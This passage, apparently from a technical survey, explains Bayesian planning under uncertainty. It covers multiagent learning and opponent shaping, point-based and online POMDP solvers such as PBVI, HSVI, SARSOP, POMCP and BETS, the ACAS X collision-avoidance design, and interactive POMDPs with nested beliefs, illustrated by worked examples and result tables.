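They compared these agents with algorithms designed to steer teams towards the best equilibrium, and with WoLF-PHC, a general learning algorithm that does not model other agents. Each game had two agents of the same type and noisy rewards. They ran each test 30 times and measured total discounted reward, which reflects rewards lost during learning as well as the final result.

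In the penalty game with a discount factor of 0.95, the specialised algorithms reached one of the best equilibria in nearly every run, but they lost so much before getting there that both Bayesian agents earned more. BVPI reached a best equilibrium in 25 runs and BOL in 14, with BOL settling for option 1 in the other 16. When Chalkiadakis and Boutilier raised the penalty to 100, Bayesian agents with good prior information about the rewards usually settled for option 1 (22 runs for BOL and 23 for BVPI). They still earned far more than the other algorithms, including two that found a best equilibrium every time.

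Another game, "Opt In or Out", tested whether agents would take a risk for a later benefit. The first agent can take a safe 6 or move both agents to a state where they earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not. With little noise, opting in and learning to match is best. The table shows how many of the 30 runs ended with the best joint plan.

| Game | Discount factor | BVPI | WoLF-PHC |
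|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game (−20) | 0.95 | 25 | 30 |
| Penalty game (−20) | 0.75 | 21 | 30 |
| Opt In or Out, low noise | 0.99 | 18 | 1 |
| Opt In or Out, low noise | 0.75 | 15 | 17 |

WoLF-PHC also earned more than BVPI in the penalty game at a discount factor of 0.75, so planning over beliefs did not always do better. In a third game, the agents had to choose the same action in five successive states to reach a reward of 10, while a reward of 2 was available at every step. BVPI learned the best plan in 7 runs at a discount factor of 0.99 and in 3 at 0.75. WoLF-PHC rarely reached the last state.

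In the games with several states, BVPI took about 0.15 milliseconds to choose an action, 8 to 24 times as long as WoLF-PHC.

These results are encouraging for small cooperative games, but they do not test the full equation. The Bayesian agents used fictitious-play beliefs, which treat the other agent as having fixed odds of taking each action, even though it was learning too. They therefore could not plan to influence it, as the equation allows. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier left richer models of other agents for later work. *A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis, 2007) extended the approach to agents that choose whom to work with.

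### When Bayesian players learn to predict each other

Game theorists had already asked what happens when every player holds beliefs about the others' strategies and plays a best reply. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if the players' priors allow for what actually happens, each player eventually predicts the course of play almost perfectly, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

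The simplest version of the condition is that each player's prior puts some positive weight $w$ on the strategy the other is really using. This is called a grain of truth. Let $Q(h)$ be the true probability of a sequence of play $h$ and $P(h)$ the probability that the player's belief gives it. The belief includes the true strategy with weight $w$, so $P(h)\ge wQ(h)$ for every sequence, and therefore

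$$E\left[\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]\le\log\frac1w$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the player's expected prediction errors over all rounds, measured by relative entropy. The bound is the same however long the game lasts. With $w=0.01$, the total is at most 4.6. Predicting 90–10 when the true odds are 50–50 adds 0.51, so the expected number of rounds with an error that large is at most about nine.

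Kalai and Lehrer's full condition is weaker and requires only that each player's belief assign positive probability to any set of outcomes that has positive probability in actual play.

Players learn to predict only what actually happens. Two players who always cooperate will predict each other perfectly without either learning how the other would respond to a defection. An agent facing an opponent who may be "grim" can therefore be certain what will happen in the next round while its belief about the opponent's type stays at $b$.

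John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the condition on priors is much harder to satisfy than it looks, because the strategy a player must allow for is itself a best reply to the other player's beliefs. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and Row wins if the coins match while Column wins if they differ. Suppose Row follows a rule that involves no randomness and is a best reply to its beliefs. Column could use a rule that works out what Row will show and shows the opposite, and so win every round. If Row's beliefs gave that rule any weight, Row would learn to predict Column's coin and start to match it, which contradicts Row losing every round. So Row's beliefs must give no weight to the rule that beats it.

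Nachbar proved a general version of this conflict between prediction and best reply for a large class of repeated games. If the players' priors cover a sufficiently varied set of strategies in an even-handed way, each player's best reply may be a strategy the other was certain would not be played. Some priors satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, for example when the players already expect a particular equilibrium, but Nachbar's result makes it hard to argue that players will arrive at such priors merely by being open-minded. A planner that adds a peer's strategy to its state may therefore still predict badly when the peer is planning the same way.

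### Peers who learn from the agent

If a peer learns, its future action distribution depends on what the agent has done, and a planner that treats the peer's action probabilities as fixed will ignore this effect. For example, a peer in the penalty game might use fictitious play, starting with a count of 1 for each of the agent's options. It begins by choosing option 1. If the agent chooses option 0 twice, the peer's counts become 3, 1 and 1. Option 0 is now worth $(30-20)/5=2$ to the peer and option 1 is worth 0.4, so the peer switches to option 0.

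The agent earns nothing in the first two rounds and 10 in each round after that. Choosing option 1 throughout would earn 2 a round, so teaching the peer earns more if the game lasts at least three rounds. With a penalty of 100, the agent has to choose option 0 ten times before the peer switches, so teaching earns more only if the game lasts at least 13 rounds.

The agent can find this plan by adding the peer's counts to its own state. The counts $c$ record the agent's own past choices, so it knows them exactly. If $\beta(c)$ is the option the peer will choose, $u$ is the payoff, and $c+e_a$ is the table with one more count for $a$, then

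$$V_k(c)=\max_a\big(u(a,\beta(c))+V_{k-1}(c+e_a)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ is the peer's learning rule. If the agent doesn't know the rule, it also needs a belief over possible rules, which it can update by watching how the peer responds. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's equation still covers this case, because a learning rule is a strategy that depends on the history.

Economists call this behaviour strategic teaching. In 2002, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong fitted a model of it to data from laboratory games. The model includes players who only adapt and players who forecast how the others will adapt. Some of the forecasters look several rounds ahead and choose actions to teach the others. The model predicted people's behaviour better than one in which everyone only adapts.

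In machine learning, the same idea became known as opponent shaping. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Ordinary learning agents adjust their own parameters $\theta_1$ to raise their expected return $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ as if the other agent's parameters $\theta_2$ would stay fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

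$$V^1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big)$$

where the added term is the adjustment that the other agent is about to make and $\eta$ is the size of its learning step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents often learned to cooperate and to answer defection with defection.

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and needs to know how the other agent learns. A 2022 method, model-free opponent shaping, removed both limits by treating the whole learning process as a longer game. Each move in this game is a choice of policy for one episode, and the state includes both agents' current policies. The shaping agent learns by trial and error which sequences of policies lead the other agent to behave in ways that benefit the shaping agent. This puts the peer's learning into the state, as in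 the penalty game, but the agent has to play through that learning many times to find out how the peer learns.

Some of the newest planners predict how their beliefs about a peer will change, but leave out the peer's own learning. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that plans over predicted beliefs about unknown parameters, which can describe other agents, and adds a reward for information. The parameters may drift over time, but the agent's actions cannot affect them. The model can therefore represent a driver whose caution is a fixed trait, but not one the agent can teach. The paper contrasts learning about others with research on deception, in which an agent controls what others learn about it.

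*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) applies the Bayes-adaptive equation to an assistant that makes proposals to a person. The assistant is unsure of hidden traits that affect the person's responses, and it plans two proposals ahead. The number of operations per choice is proportional to the square of the number of candidate proposals, times the square of the number of possible responses, times the number of points representing the assistant's belief. With 20 proposals, three responses and 1,000 points, each choice takes 3.6 million operations, and planning one more proposal ahead would multiply that by 60.

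All of these methods become less reliable when both sides try to influence each other. Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is an ordinary learner. In the penalty game, if one agent tries to teach option 0 while the other tries to teach option 2, both lose 20 every round until one gives way. To decide when to give way, each needs to estimate how strongly the other expects it to yield, which requires nested beliefs.

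## Since 2003: planning from the beliefs that can be reached

The exact algorithms found the best action for every belief, including beliefs the agent would never hold. The corridor from the first section shows how much of this work is unnecessary. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* uses a version in which every move succeeds and an agent that reaches the star starts again at random in one of the other three cells. Only six beliefs can ever arise:

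| Belief | How it arises |
|---|---|
| Cells 1, 2 and 4 equally likely | At the start, and after each visit to the star |
| Cells 2 and 4 equally likely | EAST from the start, no star |
| Certainly cell 1 | WEST from the start, no star |
| Certainly cell 2 | EAST from cell 1 |
| Certainly cell 4 | EAST twice from the start, no star |
| Certainly at the star | Any move that finds it |

A grid of beliefs whose probabilities are whole hundredths would have 176,851 points for the same corridor. If moves sometimes failed, new beliefs would keep appearing as the horizon grew, but the agent would still hold only a tiny fraction of all possible beliefs.

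In *Point-based value iteration* (2003), Pineau, Gordon and Thrun presented an algorithm that plans only for a chosen set of reachable beliefs. They argued that planners should concentrate on the beliefs an agent is likely to hold, because in most problems the agent never reaches the others.

### One line for each belief

Point-based value iteration, or PBVI, keeps a set $B$ of beliefs and stores at most one line (one conditional plan's payoff in each state) for each of them. To add a step to the horizon, it does the following for each belief $b$ in $B$:

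1. For each action and each possible observation, it finds the old line with the highest value at the belief that would follow.
2. For each action, it combines those lines with the immediate reward to make one new line.
3. It keeps the new line with the highest value at $b$ and discards the rest.

Enumeration has to combine the old lines in every possible way, but PBVI plans for one specific belief at a time, so it can choose the best line for each observation separately. With five actions, 30 observations and only five old lines, an exact step could produce about $5\times10^{21}$ candidates. PBVI with 1,000 beliefs would keep at most 1,000 lines, however long the horizon.

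Each line also gives a value for beliefs outside $B$, and the error there depends on how far away they are. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in $B$, where the distance is the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Suppose PBVI uses the line $\alpha$ at a belief $b'$ because $\alpha$ is best at the nearby belief $b$, while the missing line $\alpha'$ would have been best at $b'$. The loss is the gap between the lines at $b'$. At $b$ the gap is zero or in favour of $\alpha$, so the loss can be no larger than the change in the gap between $b$ and $b'$:

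$$\sum_s b'(s)\big(\alpha'(s)-\alpha(s)\big)\;\le\;\sum_s \big(b'(s)-b(s)\big)\big(\alpha'(s)-\alpha(s)\big)\;\le\;\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The last step holds because the total discounted rewards of two plans can differ by at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$. Every update adds an error of this size, and discounting shrinks the earlier errors, so the total error is at most

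$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is $400\,\delta$. No plan can earn more than 20, so the bound is useless unless $\delta$ is below 0.05. In the corridor, PBVI can include all six beliefs, which makes $\delta$ zero and the plan exact.

PBVI starts with the agent's initial belief and alternates between improving the lines and adding beliefs to $B$. For each belief in $B$, it simulates every action once and adds the resulting belief farthest from $B$. From the start of the corridor, if neither simulated move finds the star, WEST leads to a belief at distance 4/3 and EAST to one at distance 2/3, so PBVI adds the belief that follows WEST.

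Pineau and colleagues tested the algorithm on Tag, in which a robot chases an opponent that it can see only when both are in the same cell. Tag has 870 states, about ten times as many as most test problems of the time. Choosing the farthest belief worked clearly better on Tag than choosing random beliefs or following random actions, but the method of choosing beliefs mattered less on smaller problems.

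### Bounds from above and below

PBVI produces a plan but does not measure how far the plan is from the best one. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012; the online copy of the original conference paper) describes HSVI, a 2004 algorithm that measures this gap by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the value function. The lower bound is a set of lines, as in PBVI. The upper bound starts as the value the agent could get if it saw the state, and HSVI lowers it by recalculating the value at particular beliefs and interpolating between them.

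Each round of HSVI follows one path forward from the initial belief, then updates both bounds at every belief on the way back. At each belief it chooses the action with the highest upper bound. Suppose action A is worth between 4 and 9 and action B between 5 and 7. If HSVI chose B for its higher lower bound, that bound could only rise with further work, so HSVI might never check whether A is better. Choosing A either confirms that A is good or lowers A's upper bound until B's is higher.

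HSVI then follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, based on the observation's probability and the gap between the bounds at the belief it leads to. When the gap at the initial belief is at most a chosen $\epsilon$, the plan's value is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum.

HSVI always reaches that point eventually, but the proven limit on how long it takes is very loose. With two actions, two observations, a discount factor of 0.95 and an initial gap of 20, the limit is more than $10^{37}$ updates to reach a gap of 1. HSVI is much faster in practice, but on the larger test problems there was still a gap between the bounds when Smith and Simmons stopped their runs.

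The table shows the results on Tag. QMDP is an older shortcut that calculates the value of each action as if the agent would see the state from the next step on, then averages those values over the current belief.

| Planner | Opponent tagged | Average reward | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 17% | −16.8 | 14 |
| PBVI | 59% | −9.2 | 180,880 |
| HSVI | 100% | −6.4 | 10,113 |

HSVI matched PBVI's final score in 39 seconds, though on a smaller problem it was no faster. Smith and Simmons also introduced RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks to sample using a sensor that gets less accurate with distance. HSVI scored 15.1 on a version with 12,545 states after nearly three hours.

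*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) narrowed the set of beliefs further. Many reachable beliefs arise only if the agent acts badly, so SARSOP concentrates on beliefs that an optimal plan would reach. In the corridor, the best plan is EAST, EAST, WEST, stopping as soon as the agent finds the star. Under this plan the agent is never certain that it is in cell 1 or cell 2, so a planner needs only four of the six beliefs and can leave out the one that PBVI added first.

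SARSOP uses its current bounds to estimate which beliefs the optimal plan would reach, and revises the estimate as the bounds improve. If an action's upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, SARSOP can ignore everything that follows from the first action. SARSOP's plan earned a reward of 21.4 on the RockSample problem where HSVI's had earned 15.1.

### Searching from the current belief

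Planning can also wait until the agent has to act. An online planner searches forward from the agent's current belief, chooses one action, and searches again after the agent receives the real observation, so it does not need a plan for observations that never come.

If the planner considers every action and observation to depth $d$, its look-ahead tree has $(|A|\times|\Omega|)^d$ beliefs at the bottom. For Tag that is 3.4 million at depth three and about 500 million at depth four. One remedy is to compute rough values offline and use them at the bottom of a shallow tree. If those values are wrong by at most $e$, the value at the top is wrong by at most $\gamma^d e$. Another remedy is to expand the tree unevenly. In 2007, Ross proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Heuristic Search Methods for Online POMDPs* that a search can get within any chosen error of the optimum by expanding the beliefs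 that could reduce the error most.

Both methods need explicit probabilities and a full calculation for each belief in the tree. In 2010 Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, which needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. POMCP represents the belief with particles, a collection of sampled states. It repeats four steps for as long as time allows:

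1. Draw a state from the particles.
2. Move down the tree, where each node is a history of actions and observations. At each history $h$, choose the action with the highest score and let the simulator produce the result.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and choose random actions from there to the end.
4. Update the average total reward of every action taken on the way down.

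The score of action $a$ comes from a bandit rule:

$$V(ha)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$

$V(ha)$ is the average total reward so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how much the rule favours actions it has tried less often. The rule chooses untried actions first.

The coin from the first section, again with two decisions left, is a small example. The sure payment is 0.55, heads pays 1, and the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows six simulations with $c=1$. Whenever both actions are untried, the planner tries tossing first.

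| Simulation | Coin drawn | Score of tossing | Score of sure payment | What happens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Untried | Untried | Toss: heads. Random choice: sure payment | 1.55 |
| 2 | Bad | – | Untried | Sure payment. Random choice: toss, tails | 0.55 |
| 3 | Bad | 2.38 | 1.38 | Toss: tails. Random choice: sure payment | 0.55 |
| 4 | Good | 1.79 | 1.60 | Toss: heads. Toss again: heads | 2 |
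| 5 | Bad | 2.05 | 1.73 | Toss: tails. Toss again: tails | 0 |
| 6 | Good | 1.66 | 1.82 | Sure payment. Toss: heads | 1.55 |

After six simulations, tossing first averages 1.025 and taking the sure payment first averages 1.05. The planner would choose the sure payment, although tossing is better, with an exact value of 1.185 compared with 1.10. It would need a few hundred simulations to detect such a small difference reliably.

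The particles also give only a rough estimate of the belief at this stage. Both coins that reached the history "toss, heads" were good, so an agent that had just seen heads would be certain that the coin was good, when the correct probability is 0.9. With more simulations, about one in ten of the coins that reach that history would be bad.

Silver and Veness proved that the averages converge to the optimal values if the starting belief is correct, but their proof gives no bound on how long this takes. In 2007, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos constructed trees on which the same bandit rule takes far longer than an exhaustive search, because early results steer it away from the best branch.

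On RockSample, POMCP planned for one second per action and used some knowledge of which actions were sensible. SARSOP had an exact description of the problem and about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance.

| RockSample grid | States | Simulations without a tree | POMCP | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 9.5 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 8.7 | 20.0 | 21.6 |
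| 15 × 15, 15 rocks | 7.4 million | 7.6 | 15.3 | Not run |

POMCP also played a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states, in which the player cannot see most of the maze. It averaged a score of 260 without any knowledge of the game, compared with 130 for simulations without a search tree. In Battleship, the tree helped only slightly because the actions had similar values and the results varied a lot.

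### Sampling the rules

The coin is also a Bayes-adaptive problem, since the agent doesn't know one of the rules, the chance of heads. In the example, each simulation drew one coin and kept it to the end, without applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. Arthur Guez, David Silver and Peter Dayan used the same method in 2012 in BAMCP, a planner for Bayes-adaptive MDPs with many unknown transition probabilities.

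The method gives correct beliefs because good coins land heads more often, so more of them reach the histories that contain heads. BAMCP also saves time by drawing each transition probability only when a simulation needs it. It outperformed earlier Bayesian methods on standard test problems and worked on a grid with infinitely many cells, where no planner could list the hyperstates.

### Rare events and continuous observations

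Sampling can miss unlikely events that matter. Suppose an action has one chance in a thousand of causing a loss of 10,000, which is an average loss of 10. A planner that simulates the action 500 times has a 61% chance of never sampling the loss and therefore treating the action as free of risk. If it does sample the loss, it will usually overestimate the risk.

A rare observation can also leave the planner without a belief. If no simulated state produced the observation the agent has just received, the matching history has no particles. Even without rare observations, particles tend to collapse onto a few distinct states over a long run. Silver and Veness dealt with this by adding altered copies of existing particles, for example by swapping two ships in Battleship. Each problem needs its own way of altering particles.

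Continuous observations cause a different failure. If a sensor returns a real number, two simulations will almost never produce the same reading, so each history after the first reading has only one particle. Like QMDP, the planner then acts as if a single reading will reveal the state. Zachary Sunberg and Mykel Kochenderfer proved in 2018 that a natural extension of POMCP to continuous observations converges to the QMDP values as the number of simulations grows.

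Their planner, POMCPOW, limits the number of observations that can follow each action, so simulations have to share them. The limit grows slowly with the number of visits $N$, for example as $4N^{0.1}$ rounded up, which allows seven observations after 100 visits. POMCPOW also weights each particle by how likely it was to produce the observation.

### Planners from 2026

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2026) replaces the particles at each node with a learned vector that encodes the whole belief. To update the vector, the planner, BETS, generates new states from it, runs them through the simulator, weights them by the observation and encodes the result. Because the states are new each time, they do not collapse to a few repeated ones. Neural networks use the vector to suggest actions and to estimate values at the bottom of the tree, where POMCP uses random play.

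An earlier planner, BetaZero, also uses neural networks but gives them only the mean and spread of each variable across its particles. These can be the same for beliefs that call for different actions. Suppose two cells may each hold an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied, and under the other, either both are or neither is. Each cell is occupied with probability one half under both beliefs, so the means and spreads are identical. An action that earns a reward only when both cells are occupied is worthless under the first belief but may be valuable under the second.

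Solinas and colleagues compared BETS with BetaZero and with three planners that don't use learning: POMCPOW, DESPOT and AdaOPS. DESPOT and AdaOPS search a fixed sample of possible futures using upper and lower bounds. LightDark is a navigation problem in which the agent can locate itself accurately only near a light. The table gives average discounted rewards.

| Task | BETS | BetaZero | AdaOPS | DESPOT | POMCPOW |
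|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 20.8 | 19.8 | 21.5 | 19.5 | 11.5 |
| RockSample, 20 rocks | 15.0 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| LightDark, light at 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| LightDark, light at 10 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Pac-Man, medium maze | 78.1 | 40.9 | – | 54.2 | 36.3 |
| Pac-Man, large maze | 79.0 | 69.9 | – | 60.5 | 39.9 |

BETS did best where the beliefs were most complicated. With 20 rocks there are about a million combinations of good and bad rocks, too many for a few hundred particles to cover. Its lead over DESPOT and AdaOPS on that task was partly due to their usual upper bounds, which took too much computation. In LightDark, the belief covers a single position, and the simpler BetaZero did at least as well. BETS scored higher there on average when it used only its action network, without searching. Solinas and colleagues suspect that continuous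 observations keep the tree shallow, so each search relies on a few noisy value estimates.

BETS needs separate training for each task, and its training simulator has to reveal the hidden state. Search is also slow: 100 simulations in the large maze take 2.3 seconds, compared with 24 milliseconds for the action network alone.

Robots often have to plan much further ahead. In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this with a planner called ROP-RAS3. A fast motion planner, which ignores uncertainty, proposes whole paths to goals or to places where the robot could learn something. ROP-RAS3 then searches over these paths instead of single movements.

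It also solves a slightly different problem, which includes a penalty for departing from the motion planner's proposals. The penalty removes the need to find the best of all possible actions at each belief. If $\bar\pi$ is the distribution of proposals and $Q(b,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ at belief $b$, then

$$V(b)=\frac1\eta\log E_{a\sim\bar\pi}\big[e^{\eta Q(b,a)}\big]$$

which the planner can estimate by averaging over sampled actions. For example, suppose the motion planner is equally likely to propose two paths, worth 10 and 0. With $\eta=0.2$, the setting Liang and colleagues used, the belief is worth 7.2, which lies between the average and the maximum. The robot would take the better path 88% of the time. The solution can therefore be worse than the true optimum, especially if the motion planner rarely proposes good paths.

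Liang and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task. The table gives the success rate of the best version of each.

| Task | ROP-RAS3 | POMCP with the same kind of paths | Motion planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, locating only in a strip of light | 97% | 80% | 76% |
| Cross a maze with few landmarks | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Catch a target with four drones | 90% | 67% | 27% |
| Find a hidden goal with a robot arm | 100% | 77% | 10% |
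| Reach past obstacles on a table | 80% | 27% | 0% |
| Fetch and move a can from a full shelf | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The shelf task can take up to 3,000 steps, and ROP-RAS3 planned for about nine seconds at a time. The comparison with POMCP suggests that good paths are not enough. POMCP fixes its choice of paths when it first reaches a belief, while ROP-RAS3 keeps adding paths as it samples more states. Both rely on designers to specify which places are informative. In a few trials on a real wheeled robot, ROP-RAS3 went behind a walking pedestrian to reach its goal, while the motion planner alone ran into the pedestrian.

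### Collision avoidance in aircraft

ACAS X, one of the most safety-critical uses of these ideas, relies on a much simpler approximation. It is a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored as a successor to TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, published the specification for the airliner version in 2018.

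Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos described the design in the *Lincoln Laboratory Journal* in 2012. Before any flight, a computer solves an MDP whose state includes the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they are close horizontally and the advice already given. This produces a table with the cost of each piece of advice in each state. In flight, the system uses its sensors to estimate a distribution over states, averages the costs over that distribution and gives the advice with the lowest average cost.

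This is QMDP, so the plan leaves out how the belief will change. Suppose the other aircraft is equally likely to pass above or below. Climbing has a penalty of 100 if it passes above and 1 if it passes below, descending has the reverse, and waiting one second has a penalty of 2 either way. Climbing and descending both average 50.5, so the system waits. The penalty of 2 assumes that the system will know a second later which way the aircraft will pass. If the next readings did not show this, the system would keep waiting for too long.

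The shortcut suits aircraft because new readings arrive about every second whatever the pilot does, so the system rarely needs to choose a manoeuvre to gain information. In Tag, where the robot had to search for its opponent, the shortcut succeeded only 17% of the time.

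## Since 2005: beliefs about what other agents believe

The planners in the last section treat everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed rules. That doesn't fit another agent like the hospital porter, who is also trying to predict what the robot will do. The robot then needs beliefs about the porter's beliefs, which include beliefs about the robot, and so on without end.

### Types

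Game theorists faced the same regress in games whose players don't know each other's payoffs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) dealt with it by giving each player a type, which sums up everything private to that player, including payoffs, information and beliefs. Players know their own types and assign probabilities to the others' types.

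A short list of types can contain the whole regress. Suppose two agents stand before the doors of the tiger problem, and each has heard one growl that indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Each agent then has two possible types, "heard left" and "heard right". An agent that heard left holds this belief:

| Tiger | Other agent heard left | Other agent heard right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
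| Right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

The top row adds up to 0.85, so the agent is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. The first column adds up to 0.745, so the agent thinks there is a 74.5% chance that the other agent heard left and is therefore also 85% sure of left. The other agent's type has a table too, so the same calculation, with no new numbers, gives what the agent thinks the other believes about the agent's own beliefs, and so on to any depth.

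It is less obvious that types can describe every possible regress. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that they can, under a mild technical condition on the set $S$ of things the players are unsure of. They built the beliefs up in layers. The first layer holds distributions over $S$, the second holds distributions over $S$ and the other players' first layers, and so on, and each layer must agree with the ones below it. If $\Delta(X)$ stands for all the probability distributions over a set $X$, the set $T$ of types that results for two players satisfies

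$$T=\Delta(S\times T)$$

A player's type is a probability distribution over the unknown facts and the other player's type. Mertens and Zamir showed that a set of such types exists, even though the definition refers to itself, and that models with finitely many states can approximate it as closely as we like. Heifetz and Samet later constructed a set of all types without Mertens and Zamir's topological assumptions, but in that setting some coherent sequences of beliefs about beliefs don't correspond to any type.

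### The interactive POMDP

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) built a planning method from types. Its interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, is a POMDP whose hidden state is a pair $(s,m)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $m$ is a model of the peer.

An agent's model of a peer can be crude. It might assume that the peer acts at random or, as in fictitious play, has fixed odds of taking each action. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call such models subintentional. An intentional model is a type in Harsanyi's sense. It contains the peer's current belief and its "frame", meaning its actions, observations, rewards and rules, and it assumes that the peer plans optimally. An agent with an intentional model can predict what the peer will do in a new situation, which it could not do from counts of past actions.

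An I-POMDP agent chooses the best reply to its own belief, whereas game theorists usually look for an equilibrium among the types. The agent can therefore plan when a game has several equilibria, or when the other agent isn't playing any of them.

After the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, it updates its belief in three steps:

1. For each model $m$ it considers possible, it works out how likely the peer was to take each action $a_j$.
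2. It simulates the peer's own update. For each observation $o_j$ that the peer might have received, it computes the peer's new model $\tau_j(m,a_j,o_j)$.
3. It weights every combination by how well it explains $o$, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

In symbols,

$$b'(s',m')\;\propto\;\sum_{s,m}b(s,m)\sum_{a_j}P(a_j\mid m)\,T(s,a,a_j,s')\,O(s',a,a_j,o)\!\!\sum_{o_j:\,\tau_j(m,a_j,o_j)=m'}\!\!O_j(s',a,a_j,o_j)$$

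For an intentional model, $P(a_j\mid m)$ is zero unless $a_j$ is optimal for a peer with that belief, so the agent has to solve the peer's planning problem to compute this probability. The formula also assumes that neither agent can see or directly change the other's beliefs. The agent can influence the peer only by doing something the peer may notice.

If $\tau(b,a,o)$ is the updated belief, the Bellman equation has its usual form:

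$$V_k(b)=\max_a\Big(\sum_{s,m}b(s,m)\sum_{a_j}P(a_j\mid m)\,R(s,a,a_j)+\sum_oP(o\mid a,b)\,V_{k-1}(\tau(b,a,o))\Big)$$

The belief is again a sufficient statistic.

### Where the nesting stops

If the peer's belief covers models of the agent, which contain beliefs about the peer, the update never finishes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that a program could in general only approach the answer. They also note that an agent that always planned perfectly would have to model a peer that is modelling it, which leads to a contradiction much like the one in the halting problem. Nachbar's matching-pennies argument involves a similar conflict between predicting a peer and replying to it.

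They therefore stop the nesting at a finite "strategy level". A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the environment and treats the peer's actions as random noise in the transition probabilities. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about a level-0 peer. A level-2 agent can also have beliefs about a level-1 peer, and so on. With a finite level, the value function is the upper envelope of finitely many linear pieces, as Sondik found for ordinary POMDPs.

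Cutting off the nesting of beliefs at a finite level makes each agent assume that its peer reasons less deeply than it does, so when two level-1 agents meet, each wrongly models the other as level-0.

### Two agents and a tiger

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version of the tiger problem, each agent gets the usual rewards for its own choices. The other agent's choices matter because the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. A listening agent hears growls, as well as creaks that indicate with 90% accuracy whether the other agent opened a door, and which one.

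Suppose the agent knows that the peer, like itself, has no idea where the tiger is. The agent listens and predicts that the peer will listen too, since the peer's belief is 0.5. It then simulates what the peer may hear.

| Tiger | Peer's new belief that it is on the left | Probability before the agent's own observation |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 |
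| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 |

If the agent now hears a growl from the left and no creak, Bayes' rule gives the four probabilities in the table for the type that heard left.

The agent may instead know nothing about the peer's belief and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With one decision left, a peer opens a door only if it is more than 90% sure, so the agent expects it to open each door with probability 0.1 and listen with probability 0.8. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi used these probabilities for the noise in the level-0 model and for a rival planner, an ordinary POMDP that keeps them fixed.

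The two planners agree when one decision is left. When more are left, the level-1 planner accounts for the fact that a peer with decisions still to come is more cautious. The payoffs imply that a level-0 peer with two decisions left opens a door only if it is more than 95.5% sure which side the tiger is on, so the chance that it opens one is about 0.09 rather than 0.2. The table gives the best first move and expected total payoff for an agent that has two decisions left and knows nothing about the peer's belief.

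| Agent's belief that the tiger is on the left | Peer as noise | Peer modelled at level 1 | No peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Listen, 1.06 | Listen, 1.86 | Listen, 2.51 |
| 0.96 | Open at once, 4.60 | Listen, 5.38 | Listen, 6.38 |

At 0.96, the planner that assumes noise opens the door too early because it overestimates the risk that the peer will move the tiger, which lowers its reward by about 0.8. At 0.80, both planners choose the same plan and would earn the same reward, but the level-1 planner has the better forecast. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared the two planners by their value functions, and part of the gap in their graphs comes from this difference in forecasts.

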